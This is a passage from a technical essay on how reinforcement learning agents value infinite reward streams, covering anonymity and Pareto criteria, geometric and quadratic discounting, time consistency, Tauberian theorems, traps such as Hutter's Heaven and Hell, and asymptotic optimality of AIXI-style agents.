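Blackwell's criterion lacks two of the three properties, because it favours earlier rewards and cannot rank the doubling-run stream against a steady 1/2. The limit average also lacks two, because it ignores finite improvements and does not exist for some streams.

An incomplete ranking does no harm if the pairs it leaves unranked never arise. Jonsson notes that a stationary policy in a finite MDP produces a stream of expected rewards that is the sum of a periodic stream and one with a finite total. Average overtaking ranks every pair of such streams, and it is anonymous, Paretian and explicit.

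Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018), in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, prove something similar for pairs of streams whose difference is eventually periodic or has a finite total. They add a "compensation principle", under which delaying a stream that has a limit average by one step makes no difference if the new first reward equals that average. For example, 1, 0, 1, 0, … ties with 1/2, 1, 0, 1, 0, …, so it ranks above 0, 1, 0, 1, …. Together with the Pareto demand and the condition that adding the same stream to both sides changes nothing, this principle determines the ranking of all such pairs, and the ranking agrees with 0-discount optimality.

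### Restricting the ranking to computable streams

The doubling-run stream is computable but not eventually periodic, so a criterion for computable environments has to cover more than these pairs, but it may not have to cover every stream. There are only countably many programs, so there are only countably many computable streams, whereas Basu and Mitra's proof needs a separate stream for every real number. A complete ranking of the computable streams can satisfy both demands and come from a real-valued function. There seems to be no published proof of this exact claim, so the argument below is an inference, though its steps are standard.

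We list the computable streams, treating finite reorderings of the same stream as a single entry. As in Svensson's proof, some entries must outrank others. We build the ranking by taking the entries in order and placing each one just above the highest entry already placed that it must outrank, or at the bottom if there is none. Any placed entry that must outrank the new one must also outrank everything the new one must outrank, so it is already higher up. Every entry eventually gets a place, and the resulting ranking is complete, anonymous and Paretian.

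We can turn the ranking into numbers by adapting a method that Dubey and Laguzzi use. We assign each stream the sum of 2⁻ˢ over every s for which the stream ranks at least as high as the sth entry on the list. A higher-ranked stream gets every term that a lower-ranked one gets, plus the term for its own entry, so its number is larger.

This escapes the impossibility theorem but produces a poor criterion. If the first two entries on the list are the doubling-run stream and its mirror image, whichever comes first ranks higher. A worse case arises if the first two entries are a steady 0.4 and the stream 0.3, 1, 1, 1, …. No finite reordering of the second stream is at least 0.4 at every step, so neither entry has to rank above the other, and the second goes to the bottom even though its reward is higher at every step after the first. One could avoid this by starting from overtaking's partial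 ranking and using the list only for the pairs that overtaking leaves open, but the order of the list would still decide those pairs.

The ranking does not need the axiom of choice, since one can list programs by length and skip those that fail to produce an endless stream. But no program can compute its numbers. For any program, consider a stream that gives 0 while the program runs, a single 1 if it halts, and 0 after that. By anonymity, the stream's number is the same whenever the halt occurs, and by the Pareto demand it is higher than the number for a stream of all 0s. A close enough approximation would therefore show whether the program ever halts, which no general method can do. The same argument applies to any return that is anonymous and Paretian on the computable streams. Discounting avoids the problem because a later halt makes a smaller difference.

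A ranking of computable reward streams can also fail when rewards are random, even if their probabilities are computable. Suppose the agent chooses a first reward of 1 or 0, and a fair coin decides whether each later reward is 1 or 0. Any sequence of later rewards can occur, and the resulting stream is almost surely one that no program produces, so the ranking does not cover it.

Extending it to the other streams does not help. By the Hewitt–Savage law, an anonymous return with a well-defined expectation takes the same value for almost every sequence of fair coin tosses. Half of those sequences start with 1 and half with 0, so the expected return is the same whether the agent chooses a first reward of 1 or 0, and an agent that maximizes it has no reason to take the free reward.

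Taking expectations first avoids this problem. A computable policy in a computable environment has a computable stream of expected rewards, here 1, 1/2, 1/2, … or 0, 1/2, 1/2, …, and the ranking above puts the first one higher. But the value of a mixture then cannot always equal the weighted average of the values of its parts. Suppose it did, and set the value of no reward to 0. By anonymity, a single reward of 1 has the same positive value, a, at every step. A single reward at a step drawn at random from the first n is therefore also worth a. It has the same expected rewards as a 1/n chance of receiving 1 at all of the first n steps, so receiving all n rewards for certain is worth na. By the Pareto demand, a reward of 1 at every step is worth more than na for every n, so its value cannot be finite.

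### Is anonymity too much to ask of an agent?

Economists argue for anonymity on grounds of fairness between different people. An agent's time steps are not people, and the agent lives through them in order. Lauwers quotes the economist Tjalling Koopmans's verdict on impatience even between generations: "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin." Kenneth Arrow objected that equal weights could require the first generation to sacrifice almost everything for its successors. A single agent receives the later rewards itself, which weakens both Arrow's objection and the moral case against discounting.

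An agent has better reasons to care about stationarity, the condition that putting the same first reward in front of two streams leaves their ranking unchanged. Koopmans proved that a complete ranking of bounded streams must be a form of discounting if it satisfies stationarity and four other conditions:

- It is continuous in the same sense as in Diamond's theorem.
- The first reward sometimes matters.
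- Trade-offs among some steps do not depend on the rewards at the others.
- Higher rewards throughout never make a stream worse.

Stationarity also conflicts with stronger forms of anonymity. Suppose we could swap the rewards at steps 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on all at once, so that 1, 0, 1, 0, … tied with 0, 1, 0, 1, …. Swapping only the first two rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0, … gives 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …, so all three streams tie. The streams 0, 1, 0, 1, … and 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, … both begin with 0, so by stationarity they must still tie when we remove it, which leaves 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …. But 1, 0, 1, 0, … ties with 0, 1, 0, 1, …, and 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, … is better than 0, 1, 0, 1, … by the Pareto demand. An agent that cares about consistency therefore has good reason to reject this stronger anonymity. Ordinary anonymity, which involves only finitely many steps, is compatible with both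 stationarity and the Pareto demand, as overtaking shows.

So the reply is right that rationality does not require anonymity, but dropping anonymity leads back to discounting. The argument about mixtures does not depend on anonymity, so the values of a single reward at steps 1, 2, 3, … must still have a finite sum. A criterion that assigns finite numbers, satisfies the Pareto demand and treats mixtures consistently in this way must therefore discount single rewards. Koopmans's conditions do not determine how steeply, and the choice matters a great deal. In an example that Lauwers reproduces, giving up one unit now is worthwhile only if it yields about 16 units 200 steps later with a discount factor of 0.9862, or about 206 units with a factor of 0.9737.

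A criterion can discount single rewards and still include a separate term for the long run. Graciela Chichilnisky proposed a weighted sum of a discounted return and a measure of the stream's limiting behaviour, so that neither the present nor the distant future alone determines the ranking. Giving equal weights to the geometrically discounted return and the lower average produces a return that is explicit, complete and Paretian. It ranks "right" above "left" in the introduction's example for every N and every γ.

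A criterion that combines a discounted part with the lower average can still make an agent postpone work forever. Suppose that play gives 0.6 per step, and that 100 consecutive steps of work with no reward lead to 1 at every step afterwards. With γ = 0.95, starting work at once has a value of 0.503. Starting after 10 steps of play raises the value to 0.622, and starting after 100 steps raises it to 0.798, because delay increases the discounted part while the lower average stays at 1. Never working has a value of 0.6. There is no best time to start, and an agent that reapplies the criterion at every step will always find it better to play a little longer.

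## Discounted value as a route to undiscounted value

A criterion that assigns finite numbers, counts every improvement and treats mixtures consistently must discount individual rewards. But the discounting need not be geometric, and other forms come much closer to an undiscounted criterion.

### Moving windows and rising discount factors

The crudest attempt uses a fixed-length window that moves with the agent. At each step the agent maximizes its reward over the next h steps and ignores everything later. Chess programs plan roughly this way when they search a fixed number of moves ahead.

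In "wait or take" with h = 2, as the introduction described, Hutter's agent keeps postponing "take" and gets nothing. A longer window does not help. With h = 100, the agent always plans to choose "take" 99 steps from now.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, use nearly the same environment to show how badly an agent that changes its plans can do. They add that game-playing programs rarely seem to have this problem, presumably because most strategic games do not reward delay in this way.

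Another attempt is to keep geometric discounting and let γ approach 1. In "wait or take", the best step to take at is the first whole number at or above 1/√(1 − γ). This step goes to infinity as γ approaches 1, so the limiting policy never takes.

An agent that raises γ as it gets older can also wait for ever. Suppose it uses γ = 1 − 1/(k + 1)² at step k, which is 0.75 at step 1 and 0.99 at step 9. By the same formula, the best time to take is always the next step, so the agent never takes.

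### Weights tied to dates

These agents change their plans because the relative weight they give two future rewards depends on when they compare the two. People do this too. Lattimore and Hutter cite evidence that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow.

Hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward by 1 + κd after a delay of d days, reproduces the reversal. With κ = 0.2, the $110 is at first worth 15.3 and the $100 is worth 14.3. Thirty days later, the $110 is worth 91.7 and the $100 is worth 100.

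Lattimore and Hutter give the exact condition for avoiding such reversals. They allow the weight of a reward to depend on both its time step and the agent's current age. The agent's plans are consistent in every environment if and only if, at every age, its weights for the remaining steps are proportional to the weights it gave those steps at the start. The condition is necessary because, if the ratio between the weights of two future steps changes as the agent ages, one can choose rewards for those steps so that the agent prefers one reward at first and the other later.

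A fixed lifetime meets this condition, but a moving window does not. If the weights depend only on the delay, geometric discounting is the only kind that meets it, a result that Lattimore and Hutter trace to Robert Strotz. They also prove that the agent's loss from changing its plans is limited by the accumulated differences between its weightings at different ages, so small violations, such as rounding errors in a geometric discount, can't have disastrous effects.

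The simplest way to meet the condition is to attach a fixed weight to each date. Let γ₁, γ₂, γ₃, … be weights with a finite sum, and let Γₖ be the total weight from step k onwards. The discounted value of the rest of the stream at step k is

Vₖ = (γₖrₖ + γₖ₊₁rₖ₊₁ + γₖ₊₂rₖ₊₂ + …)/Γₖ

Dividing by Γₖ gives a stream of ones the value 1 at every age and does not change how the agent ranks policies. Vₖ exists for every bounded reward stream. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) added arbitrary discount functions, and an environment for testing their effects, to AIXIjs, a simulator for general reinforcement learning agents.

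The effective horizon, the number of steps that carry half the remaining weight, can now change with age. Hutter also uses a closely related quantity, the quasi-horizon Γₖ/γₖ, which is the remaining weight divided by the weight of the current step.

| Discount | Weight of step k | Effective horizon | Quasi-horizon | Effective horizon at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | 1 up to step m, then 0 | (m − k + 1)/2 | m − k + 1 | about 450 for m = 1,000 |
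| Geometric | γᵏ | ln(1/2)/ln γ | 1/(1 − γ) | about 14 for γ = 0.95 |
| Quadratic | 1/(k(k + 1)) | k | k + 1 | 100 |
| Power | 1/k^(1+ε), with ε > 0 | about (2^(1/ε) − 1)k | about k/ε | about 300 for ε = 1/2 |
| Near-harmonic | 1/(k ln² k) | about k² | about k ln k | about 10,000 |

A horizon that covers only half of the weight can be misleading when the other half is spread very widely. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines an effective horizon for any fraction of the weight. With γ = 0.95, the next 90 steps carry 99% of the remaining weight at any age. Under quadratic discounting, an agent at step k needs the next 99k steps to reach 99%, which is 9,900 steps at step 100.

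### When average and discounted values agree

Hutter's 2006 paper compares the limit average of a reward stream with the limit of Vₖ as k grows. In the limit of Vₖ, the weights stay the same while the agent gets older, so this is not the same as letting γ approach 1. He assumes that the weights are monotone, meaning that they never increase, and proves three theorems about arbitrary bounded reward streams:

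- If both limits exist, they are equal, whatever the discount.
- If the quasi-horizon grows at least in proportion to age and the limit average exists, then Vₖ converges to it.
- If the quasi-horizon grows at most in proportion to age and Vₖ converges, then the running average converges to the same limit.

He states the theorems for deterministic rewards and notes that they extend to probabilistic environments.

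The second theorem has a short proof. Suppose that from step k − 1 onwards, the running average stays within a small distance e of its limit a. Let δⱼ = γⱼ − γⱼ₊₁, which is never negative because the weights are monotone. The weight of each step i is δᵢ + δᵢ₊₁ + δᵢ₊₂ + …. We can therefore calculate the discounted sum by multiplying each δⱼ by the plain sum of the rewards from step k to step j and adding the results.

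Each plain sum is the total after j steps minus the total after k − 1 steps, so it differs from (j − k + 1)a by at most (j + k − 1)e. Adding up these errors and dividing by Γₖ shows that Vₖ is within (1 + 2kγₖ/Γₖ)e of a. Under quadratic discounting, kγₖ/Γₖ is k/(k + 1), so the error is less than 3e and goes to zero as e does. Under geometric discounting, kγₖ/Γₖ is (1 − γ)k, which grows without limit as k increases, so the bound becomes useless.

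The theorem fails for geometric discounting. The stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … has a limit average of 1/2, but its discounted value alternates between 1/(1 + γ) and γ/(1 + γ), or 0.513 and 0.487 for γ = 0.95. The swings are much larger for the stream in which runs of ones and zeros alternate, with lengths 1, 2, 3, 4, …, which also has a limit average of 1/2. For the same γ, its discounted value is above 0.99 at the start of the run of 101 ones and below 0.01 at the start of the run of 100 zeros. The runs eventually outgrow any fixed horizon, so the value at the start of a long run depends almost entirely on that run. Under quadratic discounting, the value of this stream converges to 1/2.

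The third theorem fails when the horizon grows too quickly. The doubling-run stream has no limit average, but its near-harmonic discounted value converges to 1/2. The run that starts at step 2ⁿ has weight roughly proportional to 1/n², so for large n neighbouring runs have almost the same weight. The horizon also covers more and more runs as the agent ages, and their 1s and 0s balance out.

Hutter proves that neither condition on the horizon can be weakened. For every monotone discount that violates the condition in the second or third theorem, he constructs a stream for which that theorem's conclusion fails.

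Monotonicity is also necessary. If the odd steps have no weight, the discounted value of 1, 0, 1, 0, … is always 0. Smoother weights can fail too. Hutter's weights (2 + cos(π√(2k)))/k² change by an ever smaller proportion from one step to the next, but they rise and fall in ever longer waves. These waves line up with the runs in the stream whose runs last 1, 2, 3, 4, … steps, so the stream's discounted value converges to 1/2 − 1/π, or about 0.18, although its limit average is 1/2.

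### A horizon proportional to age

Power discounts, including the quadratic one, have quasi-horizons that grow in proportion to age. They therefore satisfy the conditions of both the second and third theorems, so Vₖ converges if and only if the running average does.

In the doubling-run stream, for example, a run of 1s that starts at step k lasts k steps and carries half of the remaining quadratic weight. The 0s after it carry a quarter, the next 1s an eighth, and so on. The discounted value at step k is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3. At the start of a run of 0s it is 1/3, so the discounted value swings between 1/3 and 2/3, as the running average does. But the agent always has a definite number to maximize, even though the stream has no limit average.

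Hutter recommends quadratic discounting because it has this property and does not require choosing a global time scale. He compares it to human planning, since people aged k years seldom seem to plan more than about k years ahead. The growing horizon also lets an agent learn which machine in a bandit is best, whereas an agent with any fixed γ can fail to learn this.

Quadratic discounting also stops the agent in the holiday example from working for ever, because an optimal policy exists, its plans are consistent, and working for ever has a value of 0. If we ignore everything after the next holiday, then on day 100 the value of working 10 more days and taking 100 off is 0.43. The value rises to 0.67 for 30 days of work and 900 off, but is only 0.49 for 100 days of work and 10,000 off.

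The choice between "left" and "right" shows that a time scale remains, but that it depends on the agent's age. For an agent at step k, the next N steps carry N/(k + N) of the remaining weight, so it correctly goes right whenever N is less than k. The agent therefore chooses correctly for any N if the choice comes late enough, but it is very short-sighted when young. At step 1,000, it chooses correctly up to N = 999. At step 1, it already goes wrong at N = 2, whereas a geometric discounter with γ = 0.95 would choose correctly up to N = 13.

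Hutter's objection that every damping introduces a time scale therefore still partly applies. The scale is now the agent's age, which depends on when its clock started. Someone also has to choose the exponent, which sets the effective horizon at k for ε = 1, about 3k for ε = 1/2 and about 1,023k for ε = 1/10. In his 2003 paper on AIXI, Hutter acknowledged that any such multiple needs a justification. He thought a horizon proportional to age might be enough in practice, but was uncomfortable with building that limit into the theory.

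At that time Hutter preferred a "universal" discount, which gives step k the weight 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵏ⁾, where K(k) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs k. These weights have a finite sum. However old the agent is, short programs can specify some much later steps, such as step 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, which have comparatively large weights as a result. The effective horizon therefore grows faster than any computable function of age. He favoured this discount because it can imitate less patient ones if the designers shrink the later rewards accordingly.

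The universal discount is not monotone, because step 1,000,000 has a shorter description than most of the steps around it. Hutter's later theorems therefore do not cover it, and its discounted value can disagree with the limit average. A program that outputs n needs only a fixed number of extra bits to output 2ⁿ instead, so step 2ⁿ has at least some fixed fraction c of the weight of step n. So for any k, the steps 2ⁿ with n ≥ k carry at least a fraction c of all the weight from step k onwards. If a stream gives a reward of 1 at steps 2, 4, 8, 16, … and nothing otherwise, its limit average is 0, but its discounted value never falls below c. Rewards at steps with short descriptions can thus affect the discounted value substantially, however rare those steps are. The discount's weights also depend on the programming language, and no program can compute them exactly.

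Recent theory does not always allow for growing horizons. *A Model-Free Universal AI* extends its results from geometric discounting to other time-consistent discounts, but only to those that decay faster than a geometric sequence. This excludes every power discount, whose ratio between successive weights approaches 1.

### When the agent can choose between streams

Hutter's theorems concern two values of the same reward stream, but an agent can choose among many streams. The policy with the best average over n steps may not have the best discounted return, and the two optimal values may have different limits.

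When there are no choices to make, the geometrically discounted return of a bounded reward stream converges as γ approaches 1 if and only if the stream's running average converges, and the two limits are equal. Hardy and Littlewood proved this in 1914, and Oliu Barton and Vigeral (2010) quote the theorem in *A uniform Tauberian theorem in optimal control*.

This can fail when the agent has choices. In a simple form of a counterexample due to Ehud Lehrer and Sylvain Sorin, the agent waits for as many steps as it likes with no reward. It then receives a reward of 1 per step for as long as it waited, and nothing after that. Over any even number of steps, the best average reward is 1/2, which the agent gets by waiting for half of the steps and collecting for the other half. Under geometric discounting, waiting n steps has a return of γⁿ − γ²ⁿ. This is highest when γⁿ is as close as possible to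 1/2, and the maximum approaches 1/4 as γ approaches 1.

Other measures of long-run value give different answers again. Every policy here has a limit average of 0, because the rewards always run out. If an agent with quadratic discounting first meets the choice at step k, its best plan is to wait about 0.71k steps, which has a value of about 0.17 for large k. These results are consistent with Hutter's theorems, because once the agent has chosen a stream, both the running average and the discounted value converge to 0.

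Oliu Barton and Vigeral describe a physical version in terms of costs, restated here in terms of rewards. A vehicle starts at rest at position 0, can accelerate but never brake, and earns reward only while it is between positions 1 and 2. Since it never slows down, crossing the rewarded stretch takes no longer than reaching it. The optimal average value again approaches 1/2, and the optimal discounted value again approaches 1/4.

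Lehrer and Sorin (1992), in *A uniform tauberian theorem in dynamic programming*, prove that this cannot happen if the values converge uniformly over starting states. "Uniformly" means that for any margin of error, a single horizon is long enough to bring the values from all starting states within that margin of their limits. The theorem allows any set of states, with bounded rewards and a choice of next states from each state. It shows that the optimal n-step average converges uniformly as n grows if and only if the optimal discounted value converges uniformly as γ approaches 1, and that the limits are then the same. The theorem applies to every deterministic environment if we treat histories as states.

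In the waiting example, once the agent has started collecting, the optimal average from each state tends to 0 as the horizon grows, because the rewards run out. But for any horizon n, there is a state with at least n steps of reward left, where the optimal average over n steps is still 1, so the convergence is not uniform across these states.

The proof of one direction, which Oliu Barton and Vigeral adapt to continuous time, shows why this matters. If a near-optimal plan for a long horizon earns far less than the limit value early on, it must earn more than the limit value later. But the limit value cannot rise along the way, since the agent could have planned from the start to reach any state it later reaches. If convergence is uniform, the average over a long remaining stretch can't be much above the limit value. A near-optimal plan must therefore earn close to the limit value almost from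 the start. The discounted return is a weighted mixture of running averages, so it is close to the limit value too.

This argument does not apply to the waiting agent. If the agent stops waiting after 50 steps, the limit value of its state drops to 0, but it still earns 1 per step for the next 50 steps.

*A Tauberian theorem for nonexpansive operators and applications to zero-sum stochastic games* (2015) derives Lehrer and Sorin's result from a more general theorem about operators. Renault (2013), in *General limit value in Dynamic Programming*, extends the question to other weightings of the steps, including in problems with random transitions. He measures a weighting's impatience by summing the absolute changes in weight between consecutive steps, and considers sequences of weightings whose impatience tends to 0. All such sequences along which the optimal values converge uniformly have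 the same limit value.

If the ordinary averages do not converge uniformly, different patient weightings can give different values. In the waiting example, a weighting that ignores the first n steps and averages over the next n gives a value of 1. Renault builds a larger environment in which such weightings give a value of 1 from every state, but the optimal n-step averages converge non-uniformly to 1/2 from every state. He asks whether uniform convergence of the averages guarantees the same limit for every sequence of increasingly patient weightings, and proves that it does when the agent has no choices.

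Quadratic discounting becomes more patient in this sense as the agent ages. For non-increasing weights, the impatience at step k is the first weight, γₖ/Γₖ. This equals 1/(k + 1) under quadratic discounting, but stays at 1 − γ under geometric discounting.

In a finite MDP, this is enough for discounted value to approximate undiscounted value. *Uniform value in Dynamic Programming* (Renault, 2008) shows that every MDP with finitely many states has a "uniform value". This means that the optimal n-step averages converge, and that for any margin of error, a single policy stays within that margin of the limit over every sufficiently long horizon. Whenever a uniform value exists, every non-increasing weighting with a small enough first weight has an optimal value close to it. So as an agent with quadratic discounting ages in a finite MDP, its optimal value approaches the best long-run average available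 from its current state.

Some environments with infinitely many states also have a uniform value. Renault proves this for deterministic problems in which the state space is compact or nearly so, rewards vary continuously, and an agent that starts near another can always stay at least as close to the other's path as it was at the start. The vehicle violates the last condition, since two vehicles with slightly different speeds drift apart if neither can brake.

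Uniform convergence of the optimal average and discounted values does not alone guarantee a uniform value. Even when both converge to the same limit, an agent that does not know its horizon may have no policy that comes close to that limit over every long horizon. Renault credits a counterexample to Monderer and Sorin's *Asymptotic Properties in Dynamic Programming* (1993).

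## Mistakes that cannot be undone

Most of the examples so far have assumed that the agent knows its environment. An agent that has to learn about its environment can fail no matter how it values reward streams, because one action taken in ignorance may determine all its later rewards.

### Heaven and Hell

Hutter's 2003 paper on AIXI gives the simplest case, with two environments, A and B, and two actions, a and b. In environment A, an agent that starts with a receives a reward of 1 at every step (heaven), and an agent that starts with b receives 0 at every step (hell). In environment B, the outcomes are swapped. In both environments, nothing the agent does after the first step changes its rewards.

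Each environment is easy to solve on its own. It is a deterministic MDP with three states and only two possible reward streams, 1, 1, 1, … and 0, 0, 0, …. Every criterion discussed so far ranks the first stream higher, so the best policy starts with action a in environment A and action b in environment B.

An agent that does not know whether it is in A or B must choose its first action before it observes anything. Starting with a gives a limit average of 1 in A and 0 in B, and starting with b gives the reverse. A policy that starts with a with probability p therefore has an expected limit average of p in A and 1 − p in B. These add up to 1, so the highest expected limit average that any policy can guarantee is 1/2, which it gets by tossing a fair coin. Even then, each run ends in either heaven or hell, and the agent cannot correct an unlucky toss.

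Discounting does not help, because heaven is worth 1 and hell 0 for every discount factor γ and under quadratic discounting. Even an agent that cares only about the next reward faces the same choice.

This failure differs from two others that came up in earlier sections:

| What goes wrong | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The return is undefined | Limit average of the doubling-run stream | A criterion that covers every stream, such as the lower average |
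| No optimal policy exists | Total reward in "wait or take" | A policy that comes close to the optimum |
| No single policy is optimal across the class | Heaven and Hell | A smaller class or a more lenient standard |

Traps prevent any single policy from doing well in both A and B. Changing the criterion cannot solve this, because all the criteria already rank the outcomes the same way.

### Regret and self-optimizing policies

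Regret measures how much reward the agent loses by not knowing its environment. Over m steps, it is the expected total reward of the best policy for the true environment minus that of the agent's policy. In Heaven and Hell, a policy that chooses a first with probability p has a regret of (1 − p)m in A and pm in B. These add up to m, so the regret is at least m/2 in at least one of the two environments.

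Regret is sublinear if regret divided by m goes to zero as m grows. Hutter calls a policy self-optimizing for a class of environments if its regret is sublinear in each of them. Such a policy attains the best limit average (where the limits exist) without being told which environment it is in. No policy is self-optimizing for a class that includes both of the Heaven and Hell environments, such as the class of all computable environments.

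A self-optimizing policy can exist even when learning is slow. In another of Hutter's examples, only one of a large number of actions gives a reward, and the agent has to find it by trial and error. With a million actions, the agent may receive no reward for 999,999 steps. But a policy that tries each action once and then repeats the one that gave a reward never has a regret above 999,999, so it is self-optimizing.

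Regret can grow very slowly if the agent can always recover from its mistakes. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) gives a learning algorithm for finite MDPs in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The algorithm's regret grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from 1,000 steps to a million roughly doubles it. In Heaven and Hell, the same increase multiplies the regret by 1,000.

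### Judging an agent from where it stands

Hutter thought it unfair to count m lost rewards against an agent for a single decision it had too little information to get right. He suggested comparing each action with what an informed agent would do after the same history. By this measure, an agent in Heaven and Hell makes at most one error.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two standards that also evaluate the agent on its own history. Both use the gap, at each step, between the best discounted value any policy could still achieve and the value of the agent's own policy. An agent is **strongly asymptotically optimal** if this gap tends to 0 in every environment of the class, and **weakly asymptotically optimal** if the running average of the gap tends to 0 in every such environment. A weakly optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, but the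 share of steps on which it makes them tends to 0.

These standards do not measure the loss from entering hell. Once the agent is there, its value and the best achievable value are both 0, so there is no gap between them. Every policy is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal in both A and B, even though its regret is at least m/2 in one of them. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and regard it as an apparently unavoidable consequence of learning in environments with traps.

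Majeed also warns that an agent that jumps into a trap counts as optimal from then on, although an agent that knew the environment might have followed a different path and earned far more. Averaging the agent's gap from optimal over time, which he calls pseudo-regret, does not help because the gap is still 0 inside the trap. He also considers a stricter target, near-optimal value after every possible history. This target avoids the flaw, but a learner usually cannot meet it before it knows the environment, and Majeed leaves the problem unresolved.

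Even these lenient standards are hard to meet. Lattimore and Hutter consider all deterministic computable environments and policies that fix one action for each history. They prove that:

- No policy is strongly asymptotically optimal under any computable discount.
- No computable policy is weakly asymptotically optimal.
- Under quadratic discounting, no policy at all is weakly asymptotically optimal.
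- Under geometric discounting, some uncomputable policies are weakly asymptotically optimal.

The first result comes from the possibility of hidden rewards. Suppose that "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0. With γ = 0.95, an agent that chooses "down" six times in a row loses more than a quarter of its remaining value, so a strongly asymptotically optimal policy must eventually stop doing this for good. Now consider a second environment that is identical except that, after that point, the sixth "down" in a row gives a reward of 1, as does every "down" that follows. The policy never discovers this, because it observes the same things in both environments. Its value in the second is at most 1/2, whereas choosing "down" from that point on is worth 0.77.

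The agent can solve this example by randomizing its actions. Suppose it chooses "down" at step t with probability 1/ln t. This probability tends to 0, so at any late step the agent still expects to earn nearly 1/2 per step. But the probability falls so slowly that the agent is certain to eventually choose "down" six times in a row and find the hidden reward.

The same schedule fails if a run of "down" unlocks the reward only when it starts at step 8, 16, 32, 64 and so on, because the agent will probably miss all of these chances. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent called Inq whose chance of exploring depends on how much it expects to learn. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments under geometric discounting.

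The result about computable policies has a short proof. For any such policy, there is a computable environment that runs the policy's program to predict its next action, then gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. The policy earns nothing, so the gap is 1 at every step. Lattimore and Hutter do not find this very worrying, because the environment has to be about as complex as the policy and designed to defeat it.

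Under quadratic discounting, which Hutter recommends for its agreement with the limit average, the agent's growing horizon becomes a disadvantage. At step t, a hidden reward worth having may take another t steps of exploration to unlock. An agent that keeps trying will repeatedly find that half its steps so far have gone to a single attempt, so its average gap does not tend to 0. If it stops trying, it misses the reward in some environment.

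Geometric discounting has a fixed horizon, so an agent needs much less exploration. Lattimore and Hutter's agent lists all the environments in the class and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At step n, it also has a 1/n chance of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about ln n steps. It explores for only about a hundred of its first million steps, but it never stops starting new bursts, and they keep getting longer.

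Lattimore and Hutter also consider dropping the discount and capping total reward at 1, as Legg and Hutter did. They note that all the negative results still hold, but the positive one does not.

### Exploration when some actions are fatal

Cohen and colleagues assume that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning that the agent's value does not come arbitrarily close to the maximum again and again. They then prove that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their term, "incapacitated".

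The proof again uses hidden rewards. Suppose the agent has tried some course of action ten times. There is a computable environment that matches the true one so far but gives a reward of 1 at every step after the eleventh try. The agent cannot rule this environment out, so it has to try again. By the same argument, it must repeat every computable course of action infinitely often, in every recognizable kind of situation that keeps recurring. If a course of action has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 100 tries is 37%, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is about 0.004%.

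A weakly asymptotically optimal agent does little better. It may avoid destruction while opportunities to be destroyed still arise, but only if they do not keep taking up a fixed share of its time.

One of the authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, though an asymptotically optimal agent would have had to, and it bothered him that he could not settle the question and might be missing out.

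Being "incapacitated" is not always as bad as it sounds, since destruction could also become inaccessible because someone removed the danger. Cohen and colleagues concede that the word does not suit a chess program, which never had the means to destroy itself. But they argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability before it had no way to destroy itself, since even a pen can be dangerous. This seems right for an agent with anything like a person's freedom of action.

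A more modest goal is to eventually do at least as well as a mentor, who could be a human. The agent Mentee achieves this by leaving exploration to the mentor, and its probability of deferring to the mentor tends to 0. The guarantee requires a bounded effective horizon, which excludes quadratic discounting.

### The dispute over the prior

A Bayesian would reply that an agent should choose the policy with the highest expected value under its prior rather than try everything. If the prior gives environment A a probability of 2/3, starting with a is worth 2/3, and no policy is worth more. An agent that then lands in hell chose correctly but was unlucky.

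Hutter defends AIXI in this way, saying that an agent "cannot be blamed for failing" at tasks that no policy can solve. He supports this with a theorem. If some policy is self-optimizing for a class of environments, then so is the Bayesian agent that plans with a mixture of that class. So if the Bayesian agent is not self-optimizing for a class, no policy is. Classes that do have a self-optimizing policy include bandits, prediction problems and repeated games.

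As with the bandit in the introduction, a Bayesian agent may stop exploring too soon. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to that step never coming. With γ = 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start has a value of 0.59, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will never give 1 rises to 102/103. Another try then has a value of at most 0.46, so the agent never tries the action again. If the action would have given 1 from step 200, the agent gets only half of the available reward from that step on.

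Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal, but Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. Cohen and colleagues consider stopping reasonable, given what exploration can lead to.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much this defence depends on the prior. For any computable policy, they construct a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow that policy unless the policy's expected value falls close to 0. The prior still gives positive weight to every computable environment, but it adds a heavily weighted hypothesis that matches the original mixture while the agent follows the policy and gives 0 reward forever once the agent departs from it. Until the agent departs, the hypothesis and the original mixture make the same predictions, so no evidence can change their relative weights.

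Suppose the added hypothesis has 100 times the weight of the original mixture. Departing from the policy then has an expected value of at most 1/101, so the agent follows the policy whenever the policy's expected value is above 0.01. This can do harm even if the true environment contains no trap. In a bandit, the agent may stay forever with any machine that gives some reward. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, it may get only a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing.

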